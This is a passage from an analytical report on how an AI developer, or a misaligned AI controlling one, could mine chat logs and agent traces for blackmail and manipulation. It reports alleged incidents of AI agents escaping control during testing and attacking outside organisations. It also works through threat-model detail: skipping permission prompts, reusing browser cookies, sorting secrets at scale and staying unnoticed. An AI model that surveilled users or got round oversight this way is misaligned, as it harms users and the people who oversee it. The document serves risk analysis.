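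Apps that pass messages to other companies' models can also leak those messages. In early 2026, the news outlet 404 Media reported that one such app, Chat & Ask AI, had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The exposure was far larger than DeepSeek's is known to have been, and it did not require anyone to compromise a major AI developer. A careless app may be a much easier target than OpenAI for a criminal who doesn't care whose chats they get, but someone who wants a particular minister's chats has to get them from a service the minister uses.

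These cases show that outsiders can get stored records, sometimes with very little effort. None is known to have given an outsider lasting control over live traffic or what a model told its users, so they are better evidence for the risk of blackmail with stolen records than for the risk of targeted manipulation.

### Incidents that stay hidden

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly, according to IBTimes UK. The figure of 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the state's allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

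OpenAI does not yet know the full number. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company has notified more than a hundred organisations and expects its review of about 50 petabytes of data to take months. Fifty petabytes is about 580 times the text that goes through its API in a day, by the estimate given earlier. Reuters has also reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged staff investigating the Hugging Face break-in from looking into other incidents, which OpenAI denies.

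Companies can also choose not to disclose an incident. In early 2023, an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The company told its staff about the breach in April, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. Executives had kept it private on the grounds that the intruder took no information about customers.

Most of the known agent incidents came to light partly because they affected other organizations' systems. Hugging Face found intruders on its servers, and outside researchers found traces that agents had left on public websites. A model that quietly read users' chats inside its own developer would leave no trace on outside systems, and the users would have no way of knowing. The lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that chat records are safe than it would be that other companies are safe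 from attack.

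## What real conversations reveal about individuals, officials and firms

Access to a developer's records is useful only if users have revealed something useful in their conversations. A blackmailer needs embarrassing secrets, such as an affair or an undisclosed debt. Plans and intentions, such as a negotiating position or a draft law, are useful as intelligence, and psychological details, such as a person's fears, are useful for manipulation.

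Researchers have counted how often ordinary users write about such things, mostly in broad categories. The evidence on officials and firms comes largely from single cases.

### How software sorts a million chats

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, reports that ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. No team could read that many by hand, so the researchers used models to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. One model removed names and other identifiers. Another received the message, definitions of 24 categories and the ten previous messages, since a request such as "10 more" means nothing alone. It picked the category that fitted best, and the researchers saw only these labels.

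A classifier like this finds only what its instructions define. Clio, an Anthropic system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, starts without a list of topics:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a phrase or two, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
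3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description still reveals something private.

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known topics. Clio reproduced the topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, sorting the more than 40 billion conversations that OpenAI apparently held in 2025 would cost about $20 million, which anyone who controls a large AI company could afford.

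When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it leaves out two privacy steps, the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, the company used Claude to find conversations about American politics, ran Clio on them, and removed some accounts for breaking its campaigning rules. A controller would therefore have a tool that can already find the people discussing a political topic. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, but only an outsider would need to do that.

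Clio is much less suited to finding one person's secret, because it detects patterns that recur across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for rare patterns. A minister's affair might appear in a single chat, and to find it, software would have to judge every conversation separately, as OpenAI's classifier does.

### What ordinary users disclose

Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as relationships and personal reflection, which at the June 2025 volume comes to about 50 million messages a day. The figure leaves out a good deal of personal material, because the classifier gives each message one label based on what the user wants done. A request to polish a letter to an estranged husband would probably be labeled as writing, and a question about a rash as health advice.

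*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examines the content of 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address, from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models. WildChat's creators offered free access to a chatbot on a third-party website, without an account, to people who agreed to let researchers publish their chats.

A commercial detector found names, addresses or other identifying details in over 70% of the conversations. This figure is a poor guide to how exposed the users were, because many of the names belonged to fictional characters and the detector mistook fragments of computer code for web addresses. It also missed information that could hurt someone without naming anyone, such as drug use. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 to look for sensitive topics. They report that almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive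 matter that an identity detector would not cover. Healthcare came up in 4.1% of conversations, and politics or religion in 0.7%. When the researchers checked 20 positive results for each topic, an average of 87% were correct.

Erotic fiction was common in the collection. A blackmailer might treat an explicit story as a secret in itself, but it would be a mistake to read it as an account of what the user did. The team could not always tell whether the people in these stories were real.

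*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) avoids some of these problems by using complete ChatGPT histories, which people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan shared in return for payment. A model judged that 34.5% of the 1.24 million user messages included personal information. The median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history.

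The table converts the figures for some of the study's categories into messages per thousand. The last column roughly sorts these categories by possible use, which the study does not do.

| Category | Per 1,000 messages | Most likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Job and education | 87 | Plans and intentions |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 40 | Psychological detail |
| Wealth and salary | 20 | Secrets |
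| Family life and relationships | 14 | Secrets, psychological detail |
| Physical health | 13 | Secrets |
| Sexual and dating activities | 6 | Secrets |
| Political views | 5 | Psychological detail |
| Mental health | 5 | Secrets, psychological detail |
| Criminal records | 1 | Secrets |

Ordinary messages about work and mood greatly outnumber those that appear to involve a crime, which suggests that chat logs are more useful to a manipulator or a spy than to a blackmailer. The most damaging categories are also the hardest to interpret, since a message about criminal records might come from a law student or a worried landlord.

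The argument about leverage, however, depends on the share of people with a damaging chat, which can be far higher than the share of messages. The donors averaged roughly a thousand messages each. If messages about criminal records, at a little over one per thousand, were scattered at random, nearly three-quarters of the donors would have at least one. The real distribution is surely uneven, because somebody awaiting trial may write hundreds while most people write none. Zaman and Garimella give each category's share of messages, which isn't enough to work out how many people those messages came from.

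### Who is missing from the samples

Each of these studies leaves out people who matter here. OpenAI's sample excluded business accounts, users who had opted out of training, and deleted conversations, so it probably underrepresents people with secrets. The Clio study also left out business customers, and its results describe Claude's users, who ask for programming help much more often than ChatGPT's users do.

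WildChat may err the other way. Its users did not need an account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some went there to hide activity that could have got them banned elsewhere. Willison writes in *What do people really ask chatbots?* that the Washington Post sorted 458 WildChat queries and put 21% under creative writing and role-play. OpenAI's figure for games and role-play on ChatGPT is 0.4%, though that category is narrower.

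The people who gave Zaman and Garimella their histories had agreed to sell them to strangers. Cabinet ministers and people who remember typing a confession are unlikely to do that.

The headline rates are compatible because they measure different things in different groups: 70% is the rate for any identifying detail, 34.5% for any personal fact, 15% for a sensitive subject, and 1.9% for a request about relationships or feelings. None of them measures how often a message would damage the person who wrote it.

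### Reading a person's character

Users supply psychological detail without much prompting. In a small study of students, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), one participant described typing long "brain dumps" to ChatGPT about studies and career, and had told it about fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. One student's account doesn't show how common this is, but it helps explain why a chat log can be more revealing than an email archive, since people write emails for a reader whose opinion they care about.

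A model can also infer things that users never state. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which a user stated an age, gender, religion or similar trait, then asked a model to guess these traits from the remaining messages. Out of a perfect 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group on F1, a measure that combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of cases it found.

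Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. It also put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. Among 212 Indian users, its guesses about voting preference scored only 0.52, although guesses based on the same people's Google searches scored lower.

A compromised developer could look up a minister's age and party, so these errors would hardly hinder it. They matter more because they suggest that a model might also get her character wrong. An adviser that wrongly classified her as a young engineer could give her unsuitable advice. The researchers used Llama 3.3, a freely available model well behind the best of 2026, so a current model may make fewer mistakes.

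### Shared chats that search engines found

In the summer of 2025, outsiders could read ChatGPT and Grok conversations that many users had thought were private. Both chatbots let users share a conversation by creating a web page for it, and Google included many of these pages in its search results.

ChatGPT users had to tick a box to make a shared chat searchable. OpenAI withdrew the option after complaints, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). The shared chats included evaluations of job applicants, proprietary code, mental health disclosures and confessions of crime, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*.

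Grok gave no such warning. Search engines indexed more than 370,000 of its chats, including medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password, according to Nolan (2025), *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*. 9to5Mac, citing Forbes, notes that uploaded documents were exposed too. Nolan counts "hundreds" of sensitive prompts, which would be less than 0.3% of the total, but that is a minimum because probably nobody had read all 370,000.

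The same thing happened to Claude in July 2026. People on Reddit found a search phrase that brought up shared chats containing cryptocurrency wallet keys, names, addresses, erotica, work notes and fake book reviews, as Nolan (2026) describes in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*. Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines lists of shared chats, and that users had made the chats public by sharing them. Nolan reports that almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations were exposed the year before, while the Grok article gave just over 4,500, probably because the two figures count different things.

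Forbes identified and contacted two Grok users, neither of whom knew their chats were public. An outsider can therefore sometimes identify the person behind a chat without access to the user's account.

Shared chats are hard to interpret as a sample. Users chose to show them to someone else, so the worst secrets are probably missing, but people may also be keener to share a moving conversation than a recipe. According to beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*, the Washington Post analysed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and the Internet Archive had saved. About 10% of the 47,000 concerned emotions, role-play or social contact, according to a summary on Slashdot, several times OpenAI's figure for similar topics. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) uses 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT,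 Copilot and Gemini, so it covers more assistants but has the same selection problem.

### What is known about officials

In March 2025, New Scientist used freedom of information law to obtain some of the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant.

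A blackmailer could do nothing with the released questions. The podcast question shows that he wanted publicity, which is unsurprising in a politician. The question about small businesses shows what he was working on, which a lobbyist might have liked to know early. But his department had refused a request for his entire history because it included personal use, and released only what he had written in his official capacity. One would expect a department to release the harmless part, so the case is weak evidence of what else ministers type.

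In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. His examples included asking what others had done and whether the government should do the opposite. After criticism, his spokesman said Kristersson did not enter sensitive information.

Even if the spokesman was right, such questions could reveal plans. A series of them might show which policies a prime minister doubted before his party knew. They also give whoever controls the assistant a chance to influence him, because he has asked it to challenge his views and would not be surprised when it did.

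The most serious documented case concerns Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of CISA, the US agency that helps protect government networks. In summer 2025 he uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT, according to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*, which relies on unnamed officials who spoke to Politico. The files were not classified. CISA said he had permission to use ChatGPT with official controls in place, and called his use "short-term and limited".

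Contracting files might help a rival bidder, or an intruder who wanted to know an agency's suppliers. The upload could also have served as leverage, since an official who had broken the rules might want to keep that secret. But this upload had triggered automated alerts at the agency and senior officials had reviewed it, so it was no longer a secret that could be used to threaten the official. TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT* reports that the review's conclusions are unclear.

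His department, Homeland Security, blocked ChatGPT for most staff, and he had asked for an exception. The department's policy requires an investigation when restricted documents get out, and penalties range from retraining to suspension of a security clearance. The Independent quotes CISA as saying it still blocks ChatGPT by default.

Congress has been loosening its rules on AI assistants. In June 2023, the House of Representatives limited its offices to the paid version of ChatGPT, for research and evaluation only, and with no sensitive data. It banned Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024, then announced in September 2025 that staff would get a version of it. Approved tools reduce the temptation to use a private account for work, but rules and network alerts do little to stop an aide from pasting a draft into an assistant on her own phone.

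### Code, contracts and plans

Firms face much the same problem, because a lot of work passes through personal accounts. Chatterji and colleagues classified 27% of consumer messages in June 2025 as work-related, or about 716 million a day. None of these came from business subscriptions, so the contracts that protect employers' data would not normally have covered them.

About 40% of work messages were requests for writing. Of all writing requests, at work and elsewhere, two-thirds were for ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied. If the same proportion held at work, people pasted or typed existing work text into consumer accounts about 190 million times a day. Much of that text was surely routine, but a system could still pick out a good deal about mergers, lawsuits and dismissals.

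Mireshghallah and colleagues give examples of such text. One user pasted a business email reporting that the other side in a negotiation had agreed to 1.75 instead of 2.00. Another pasted code that contained its author's company email address. The team tried to measure how often people quoted emails and messages, but dropped the category because GPT-4 identified it correctly less than 70% of the time. They therefore have no reliable rate for the kind of text most likely to disclose a firm's plans.

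Pasted code can also expose credentials. Most of the strings that the detector had labelled as international bank account numbers turned out on inspection to be access tokens, which let one piece of software log in to another. Zaman and Garimella found account credentials in about 8,000 messages. These could let a controller into a firm's systems, which may be more useful than any secret about its staff.

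Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Samsung had banned staff from using generative AI tools after engineers uploaded sensitive source code to ChatGPT. Companies that sell software to block such uploads publish figures on how common they are, but these companies have an obvious interest in reporting high numbers.

Plans are probably the most valuable content that firms disclose, but they lose value quickly. A bid price, for example, matters only until the contract is signed, so a controller who wanted to use it would need live traffic or very recent records. An embarrassing secret from 2023 may still work as leverage years later.

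### What nobody has counted

No published study shows how often powerful people put damaging material into accounts that a developer retains. The invented example about Congress assumed one in ten, and the evidence here gives no good reason to change that number. The studies describe ordinary users, and the officials whose chats are documented came to light through a records request, an interview and a leak. Even if investigators picked three officials at random and found nothing damaging in their chats, the share of officials with damaging chats could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

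The rate may be low, because senior people have lawyers, aides and security briefings, and many grew up without chatbots. But they have more to worry about and fewer people to confide in. The financial executive in *Heppner* had lawyers and still worked through his defence with Claude.

Part of OpenAI's usage study matched about 130,000 ChatGPT users to job records showing their occupation, seniority and employer's size. An outside company held the records, and Chatterji and colleagues could request only totals covering at least 100 people, so they never saw an individual's record. The same design could show how often senior managers or government staff write about sensitive subjects, without anyone reading a chat. A controller who ignored the 100-person minimum could use the same kind of match to list users by name.

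## What agent traces add to chat logs

The studies of real conversations count what people typed or pasted. An agent also fetches material itself, so its developer can receive emails, files and web pages that the user has never shown to an assistant and may not have opened for years. This material may include something damaging from the inbox of a minister who would never confess anything to a chatbot.

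Several companies now sell agents of this kind. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* names Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark as rivals to OpenAI's dots. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. In December 2026, OpenAI had dots enabled by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to its announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. It is unclear how many officials use them.

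### From connector to trace

When a user connects Gmail to ChatGPT, Google shows her which permissions ChatGPT requests. If she agrees, Google issues an access token, which lets ChatGPT access her account without her password. According to OpenAI, the Google data that ChatGPT can reach includes Gmail, Calendar, Contacts and Drive, as well as recordings and transcripts of video calls.

The agent then works in a loop. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example a search for all email from one person since September. The developer's software sends the request to Google with the token and adds the result to the model's input. The model then answers the user or makes another request. One task can take dozens of these tool calls. Each result therefore passes through the machines that run the model, even if none of it appears in the answer.

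### Preparing for tomorrow's meeting

Suppose the finance ministry official asks an agent to prepare her for a 10 a.m. meeting tomorrow about renewing a tax software contract. The details in this table are invented. The last column shows what the chat log would contain if she asked an assistant without tools for the same help and pasted nothing in.

| Tool call | What comes back | Chat log without tools |
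|---|---|---|
| List tomorrow's calendar entries | The time, place and guests, and the rest of her day, including a hospital appointment at four | She has a meeting at ten |
| Look up the guests in her contacts | Job titles, phone numbers and some private email addresses | Perhaps the supplier's name |
| Search three months of email for the guests | Fourteen threads, including the supplier's latest price and a complaint from her deputy about how she runs the project | Nothing |
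| Find the briefing paper in her files | The passages on price, including the most the ministry will pay | Nothing |
| Fetch the transcript of the last video call | Who argued for which supplier, word for word | Her own summary, if she gives one |
| Open the ministry's purchasing website | Pages from rival bids, with screenshots | Nothing |
| Write the briefing | One page on this meeting | One page of general advice on negotiating |

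On her screen, both versions show a short request followed by a page of text. But a complete trace would hold everything in the middle column, plus the agent's requests and the time of each. If the results came to 15,000 words and the briefing to 500, she would see only about 3% of the text. The hospital appointment and the deputy's complaint might not appear in the briefing.

How much of a file a search returns depends on the design. In a paper on the security of its apps, OpenAI says that when ChatGPT uses a file to supplement an answer, it processes only the passages it retrieved and does not attach the whole file. This would keep most of the briefing paper out of the trace, but not the ministry's maximum price, because a good search for this meeting should find it.

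### Disclosure without a decision

A user who pastes an email into a chat has usually at least looked at it, but one who connects an agent to an account approves the connection once and cannot know what each later search will return. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which covers an earlier product, advises against requests such as "Check my email and handle everything". The advice is sensible, but newer agents are more or less designed for such requests.

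In one test, the coding tool Grok Build uploaded about 26,000 times as much data as its task needed. The ratio would probably be much smaller for a mailbox search, because coding agents work on whole collections of files. A web browser can also gather more than its user expects. Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that OpenAI's Atlas browser had saved details about sexual and reproductive health services and the name of a real doctor, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield*. Her finding doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI has since moved Atlas features into its other apps and scheduled the browser to stop working in August 2026, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

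Some of the material also goes to other companies. ChatGPT may use information from a connected app to word a web search, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, so a search for the supplier's finances could hint at the contract. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* lists what the apps receive: relevant parts of the conversation, the user's IP address and, where permitted, saved memories. An outsider could steal the same facts from any of these companies.

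### Why fetched material is easier to use

Emails are easier for a model to interpret than chats, because they usually come with a sender, a recipient and a date. The date shows whether a plan is still current. A genuine email would also make a threat more convincing than a chat that the target could dismiss as idle curiosity.

Email can still mislead a reader, because people joke with colleagues, receive fraudulent messages and make accusations that turn out to be wrong. The deputy's email shows that he complained, but he may be the one running the project badly.

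Traces also show how people are connected. A reader could learn from cc lists and calendars whom the official consults before a decision, which journalist she meets for lunch and when she is usually away. This would help a controller choose targets. A minister's correspondence, for example, might reveal an adviser whose drafts she always signs, which a staff directory would not show. Chat logs contain much less information about these relationships because people seldom explain their office politics from scratch.

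### People who never signed up

The deputy in the example may never have used an AI assistant, but his complaint has now passed through a developer's servers. He did not accept the developer's terms, probably does not know his email is there, and has no account through which he could find and delete it.

This makes avoiding AI a weaker defence than it seems. Suppose a member of Congress has no AI account but writes regularly to ten people, each of whom has a one-in-five chance of having connected a mailbox to the compromised developer's agent. If those chances are independent, there is about an 89% chance that at least one has done so. These figures are invented, like the 60% of members who used the assistant in the earlier example, but they show why the developer might obtain messages written by many more members than use its assistant.

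An agent connected to a mailbox adds to the trace only the emails it fetches, and it may never fetch the member's. The ten correspondents also have only what the member sent them, which might be nothing more sensitive than thank-you notes. The exposure is greatest for people whose close aides or relatives use agents.

### A connection that stays open

A stolen archive of traces contains only what agents fetched before the theft. Someone who controlled the developer could also run new searches through a live connector. If the token allowed it, they could search the official's mailbox for email she received ten years before she first used ChatGPT. Short retention periods at the developer would not prevent this, because her email provider stores the messages.

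The connection can also supply new material while the user does nothing. Eligible ChatGPT users can set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail or Slack message meets their conditions, and OpenAI tells them to disconnect Gmail to stop the related mailbox monitoring. When dots have no task, they do what OpenAI calls "proactive research" in connected apps. The Indian Express reports that in this mode they can read but cannot send messages, change an app's contents or control the browser. This restriction helps limit mistakes by an honest agent, but it does much less against somebody gathering intelligence, who mainly needs to read.

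OpenAI offers permission settings that range from "Always ask" to, for some apps, "Allow all actions". OpenAI says these settings change when ChatGPT asks before using its access, but not how much access it has. OpenAI's own software produces these requests for permission, so a controller who could alter that software might skip them. Google's limits would be harder to get around because Google checks them itself, so a token that permits only reading cannot be used to send an email, whoever holds it.

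A controller with a token that permits writing could act in the official's name. It could decline a meeting or send a colleague a message that the colleague would have no reason to doubt. This kind of manipulation would not require persuading the official of anything. Writing is also riskier than reading, because the message may stay in her sent folder and the colleague may mention it to her.

For websites without a connector, ChatGPT can use a browser on a separate computer in the cloud, which keeps working after the user switches off her own. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that her password goes straight to that browser, that the model cannot see it and that ChatGPT does not store it. But the browser uses a cookie, a small file that identifies her to the website, to stay signed in for future tasks until the session expires or she clears it. Notebookcheck points out that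 anyone with such a cookie can enter the account without the password or the second factor. So although hiding the password protects her well against a model that can only read what appears in its text, somebody who controls the computer on which the browser runs could still use the cookie to enter her account.

### What developers keep of a session

The stored trace may be less complete than the one in the example, because developers treat its parts differently. The table gives the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for several of these parts. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A dash means the source contains no rule on that point.

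| Record | How long it lasts | Zero data retention (ZDR) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: app data in a ChatGPT conversation | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | — |
| OpenAI: screenshots and browsing history from ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days | — |
| OpenAI: sign-ins in the cloud browser | Until they expire or the user clears them | — |
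| OpenAI: responses stored by its main API for agents | At least 30 days by default | Covered, with limits |
| Anthropic: data that passes through its MCP connector | According to its standard policy | Excluded |
| Anthropic: files in the containers where Claude runs code | Up to 30 days | Excluded |
| Anthropic: screenshots from its computer-use tool | The customer stores them and decides | Covered |
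| Anthropic: sessions of its Cowork agent in the cloud | No default retention period | Excluded |

Who stores an agent's screenshots, and for how long, depends on the product's design. With Anthropic's computer-use tool, the customer's own software takes and stores the screenshots, although the model still has to receive them. OpenAI's agent, since withdrawn, kept screenshots in the user's history, and OpenAI allowed itself three times as long to delete them as it allows for an ordinary chat. For the cloud browser that replaced the agent, OpenAI sets no separate period for screenshots and refers users to their general data settings.

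Customers can also lose zero data retention by accident when they use Anthropic's MCP connector, for example to let Claude read a bank's documents. With OpenAI, tools connected through MCP belong to outside companies, and OpenAI warns that those companies' retention policies apply to whatever the model sends them, so the customer would have to check each company's policy.

Buying a model through another company does not always keep an agent's text away from the model's developer. When customers use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic is still the data processor. On Google Cloud, Anthropic's role depends on whether the customer picks the version Google manages or the one Anthropic manages.

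Employers can also hold copies. According to OpenAI, authorised administrators in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces may be able to see records of ChatGPT's requests to an app and related information from the app's response. Employers could use these records to check for misuse independently, as long as the compromised developer does not falsify them. The record for the withdrawn ChatGPT agent included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, such as its requests to apps, so an employer investigating a strange email could not have used it to trace the steps that produced the email.

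Training creates another copy for some users. OpenAI may train on information from apps if a consumer leaves the relevant setting on, but its rules for Google services are stricter. It does not train its general models on data directly from a connected Google app, except when users submit the conversation as feedback, paste the material in themselves or receive it in ChatGPT's response. If the official's briefing quoted the supplier's email, at least that part would fall within the exception. The deputy's complaint would not, unless the agent mentioned it. OpenAI does not train on business workspaces by default, so the exception matters most to officials who use private accounts for work.

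### Agents on the user's own machine

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can install on their own computers and connect to a model of their choice. The agent's files, notes and access tokens can stay on that computer. But if the official ran the meeting task this way with an OpenAI model, the model would still need to read the calendar, emails and transcript, so OpenAI would receive nearly the same text as before. Under its default API terms, OpenAI could keep that text in abuse logs for up to 30 days.

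OpenAI would not hold her Gmail token, though, so a controller there could not search her mailbox while the agent was idle. When the agent was running, a compromised model might request more email than the task needed, and the agent might fetch it. Those requests would pass through software on her computer, where she or her ministry could restrict them or find them in a log. This is a considerable advantage over an agent whose only full trace is held by the developer, provided somebody checks the log.

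Commercial products that work with local files can still send data off the user's computer. OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, Work, can run on the user's computer and open local files, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* notes that messages and task context "may be stored in the cloud" even then. Anthropic says its add-in for Microsoft Office keeps content in local storage, along with the credential it uses to reach the model. A thief would have to get into each computer to collect those files, but the text the model reads still has to leave the machine.

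Only a model that runs on the user's own hardware keeps the text away from every developer. Such models are generally weaker than the leading commercial ones, and a busy official may not accept worse briefings to avoid a danger she considers remote.

### Narrow permissions and too much text

An organisation can limit what agents reach. In guidance for schools, OpenAI says administrators can switch off individual actions, such as listing recent files, while leaving search available. Some connectors also offer sync, which copies and indexes a whole source in advance. Without sync, ChatGPT sends a new request each time the user asks something, so the developer gets the results of that request rather than an index of the whole source.

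Some public bodies have stricter rules. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, cannot use tasks that start when an email arrives. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work* bars staff at the California public university from using that agent with Level 1 (confidential) or Level 2 (internal) data. Such a rule depends on staff following it, and an agent searching a mailbox cannot be relied on to identify Level 2 emails.

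A ministry might worry more about staff who connect their work email to a private ChatGPT account. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to block new connections of this kind for supported apps. The block does not disconnect existing ones, so a ministry would need to find any of those itself.

Tokens give some protection because another company can cancel them. If people learned that OpenAI was compromised, Google could presumably revoke ChatGPT's access to every Google account at once. The controller could then no longer read those accounts live, but would keep any traces already copied. The risk of losing access also gives a controller who relies on connectors another reason to avoid being noticed.

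The volume of text would be a serious obstacle to reading everyone's traces. If the official made one request like the meeting task on each of 220 working days, the results would come to about 3.3 million words a year, 330 times the ten thousand words per user assumed earlier. Much of this would be newsletters, signatures and the same threads fetched repeatedly, so a developer might reasonably keep a summary and discard the rest. A system with 1% of OpenAI's API capacity could read the official's traces for the year in about two seconds. If all of ChatGPT's 100 million paying users worked this way, the same system would need about five and a half years to read one year's traces, so its controller would have to choose whose to read.

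## Experiments in finding secrets in large collections of private text

Most of what people write to colleagues or assistants is routine, so someone who has a mailbox or chat history still has to find the few lines that matter. Ordinary software can find credit card numbers because they follow a fixed pattern, but an affair or a plan to resign may become apparent only to a reader who compares dozens of messages.

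### The Enron emails

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, US regulators published about half a million emails that 150 of its employees had sent or received. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used these emails as a stand-in for the files a criminal might find on a victim's computer. They sorted the emails into 150 overlapping sets, one for each employee, and gave the sets to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, without telling it to look for affairs.

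The model inferred that one options trader was having an affair with a colleague. It labeled one woman his wife because they wrote about groceries and errands, and another his lover because they flirted and met in secret. The researchers say this was correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that found the affair reliably, and running it on all the emails would cost several thousand dollars.

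Cheaper models were good enough for finding passwords. They found more than 600, and over 95% of the strings they flagged were passwords. A standard tool for detecting leaked data found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of the strings it flagged were correct. The standard tool cost $1.50 to run, and the models cost $60 to $100. The models' advantage in detection grew when the researchers translated a sample of 1,000 documents, half of which contained passwords, into other languages. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin the standard tool found only 21 passwords, while the models' results varied by about 6% between languages.

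The affair is the more relevant result, because the model had to combine hints from many emails. A developer can do the same with a user's whole chat history. But the Enron emails have been public for more than twenty years, so Claude may have been trained on them or on articles about them. That would make the test easier than a search through records that weren't in its training data.

### Photos, phone calls and scanned files

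Users also upload images and recordings. Carlini and colleagues ran a model on 540 photos that one of them had taken in 2024. The model extracted relatives' names, birth dates, addresses and professions from scanned documents among the photos, and information about the author's health from an invoice.

Another model searched 680 Enron recordings, about 23 hours of audio, and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. In one, the speakers seemed to be inventing a reason to shut down a power plant. The search cost up to $15, far less than paying someone to listen for three working days.

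The weakest result came from a random sample of a million images from the public web. The model flagged 210 as possibly containing sensitive financial information, but only 12 did. Most of the rest were stock photos or generic pictures, such as mock credit cards. The search cost about a cent an image, or roughly $830 for each of the 12.

The model wrongly flagged only about one harmless image in 5,000, but genuine finds were so rare that false positives outnumbered them by more than sixteen to one. The results for passwords were much better, partly because Enron's staff emailed them so often. Damaging secrets in officials' chats are probably closer in frequency to the financial documents than to the passwords, so a model could classify nearly every user correctly and still be wrong about most of the users it flags.

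### What it costs to read one person

If "several thousand dollars" means $3,000, reading the Enron emails cost $20 per employee. In another test, Carlini and colleagues paid $3 per million tokens for a slightly newer Claude model. At that price, $3,000 buys a billion tokens, or nearly seven million per employee.

The table applies the same price to other collections, and also an assumed price of 30 cents for a late-2026 model that reads as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A tenfold price drop is plausible, since GPT-4o mini beat the original GPT-4 at finding Enron passwords and cost over a hundred times less than GPT-4 did at launch. The figures for chats and agent traces use the earlier illustrative assumptions of ten thousand stored words per user and 3.3 million words of traces per official per year. They count only the text the model reads, not its much shorter replies.

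| Collection | Tokens | At $3 per million | At 30 cents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's stored chats | 13,000 | 4 cents | 0.4 cents |
| One Enron employee's email | 7 million | $20 | $2 |
| One official's agent traces for a year | 4.4 million | $13 | $1.30 |
| Stored chats of 535 legislators | 7 million | $21 | $2.10 |
| Stored chats of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users | 16 trillion | $48 million | $4.8 million |

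A misaligned AI in control of a developer would not need to steal data or pay for an account, so to it these prices are only a rough measure of how much computing it would have to hide.

After this first reading, the controller would have to check the results. If the model flagged one ChatGPT user in a hundred, it would list 12 million people. At ten minutes each, checking them would take two million hours, which is about a year of full-time work for a thousand people. Models could do much of this too, but a person or a model would still have to decide which findings were true, which people mattered and what to ask of them.

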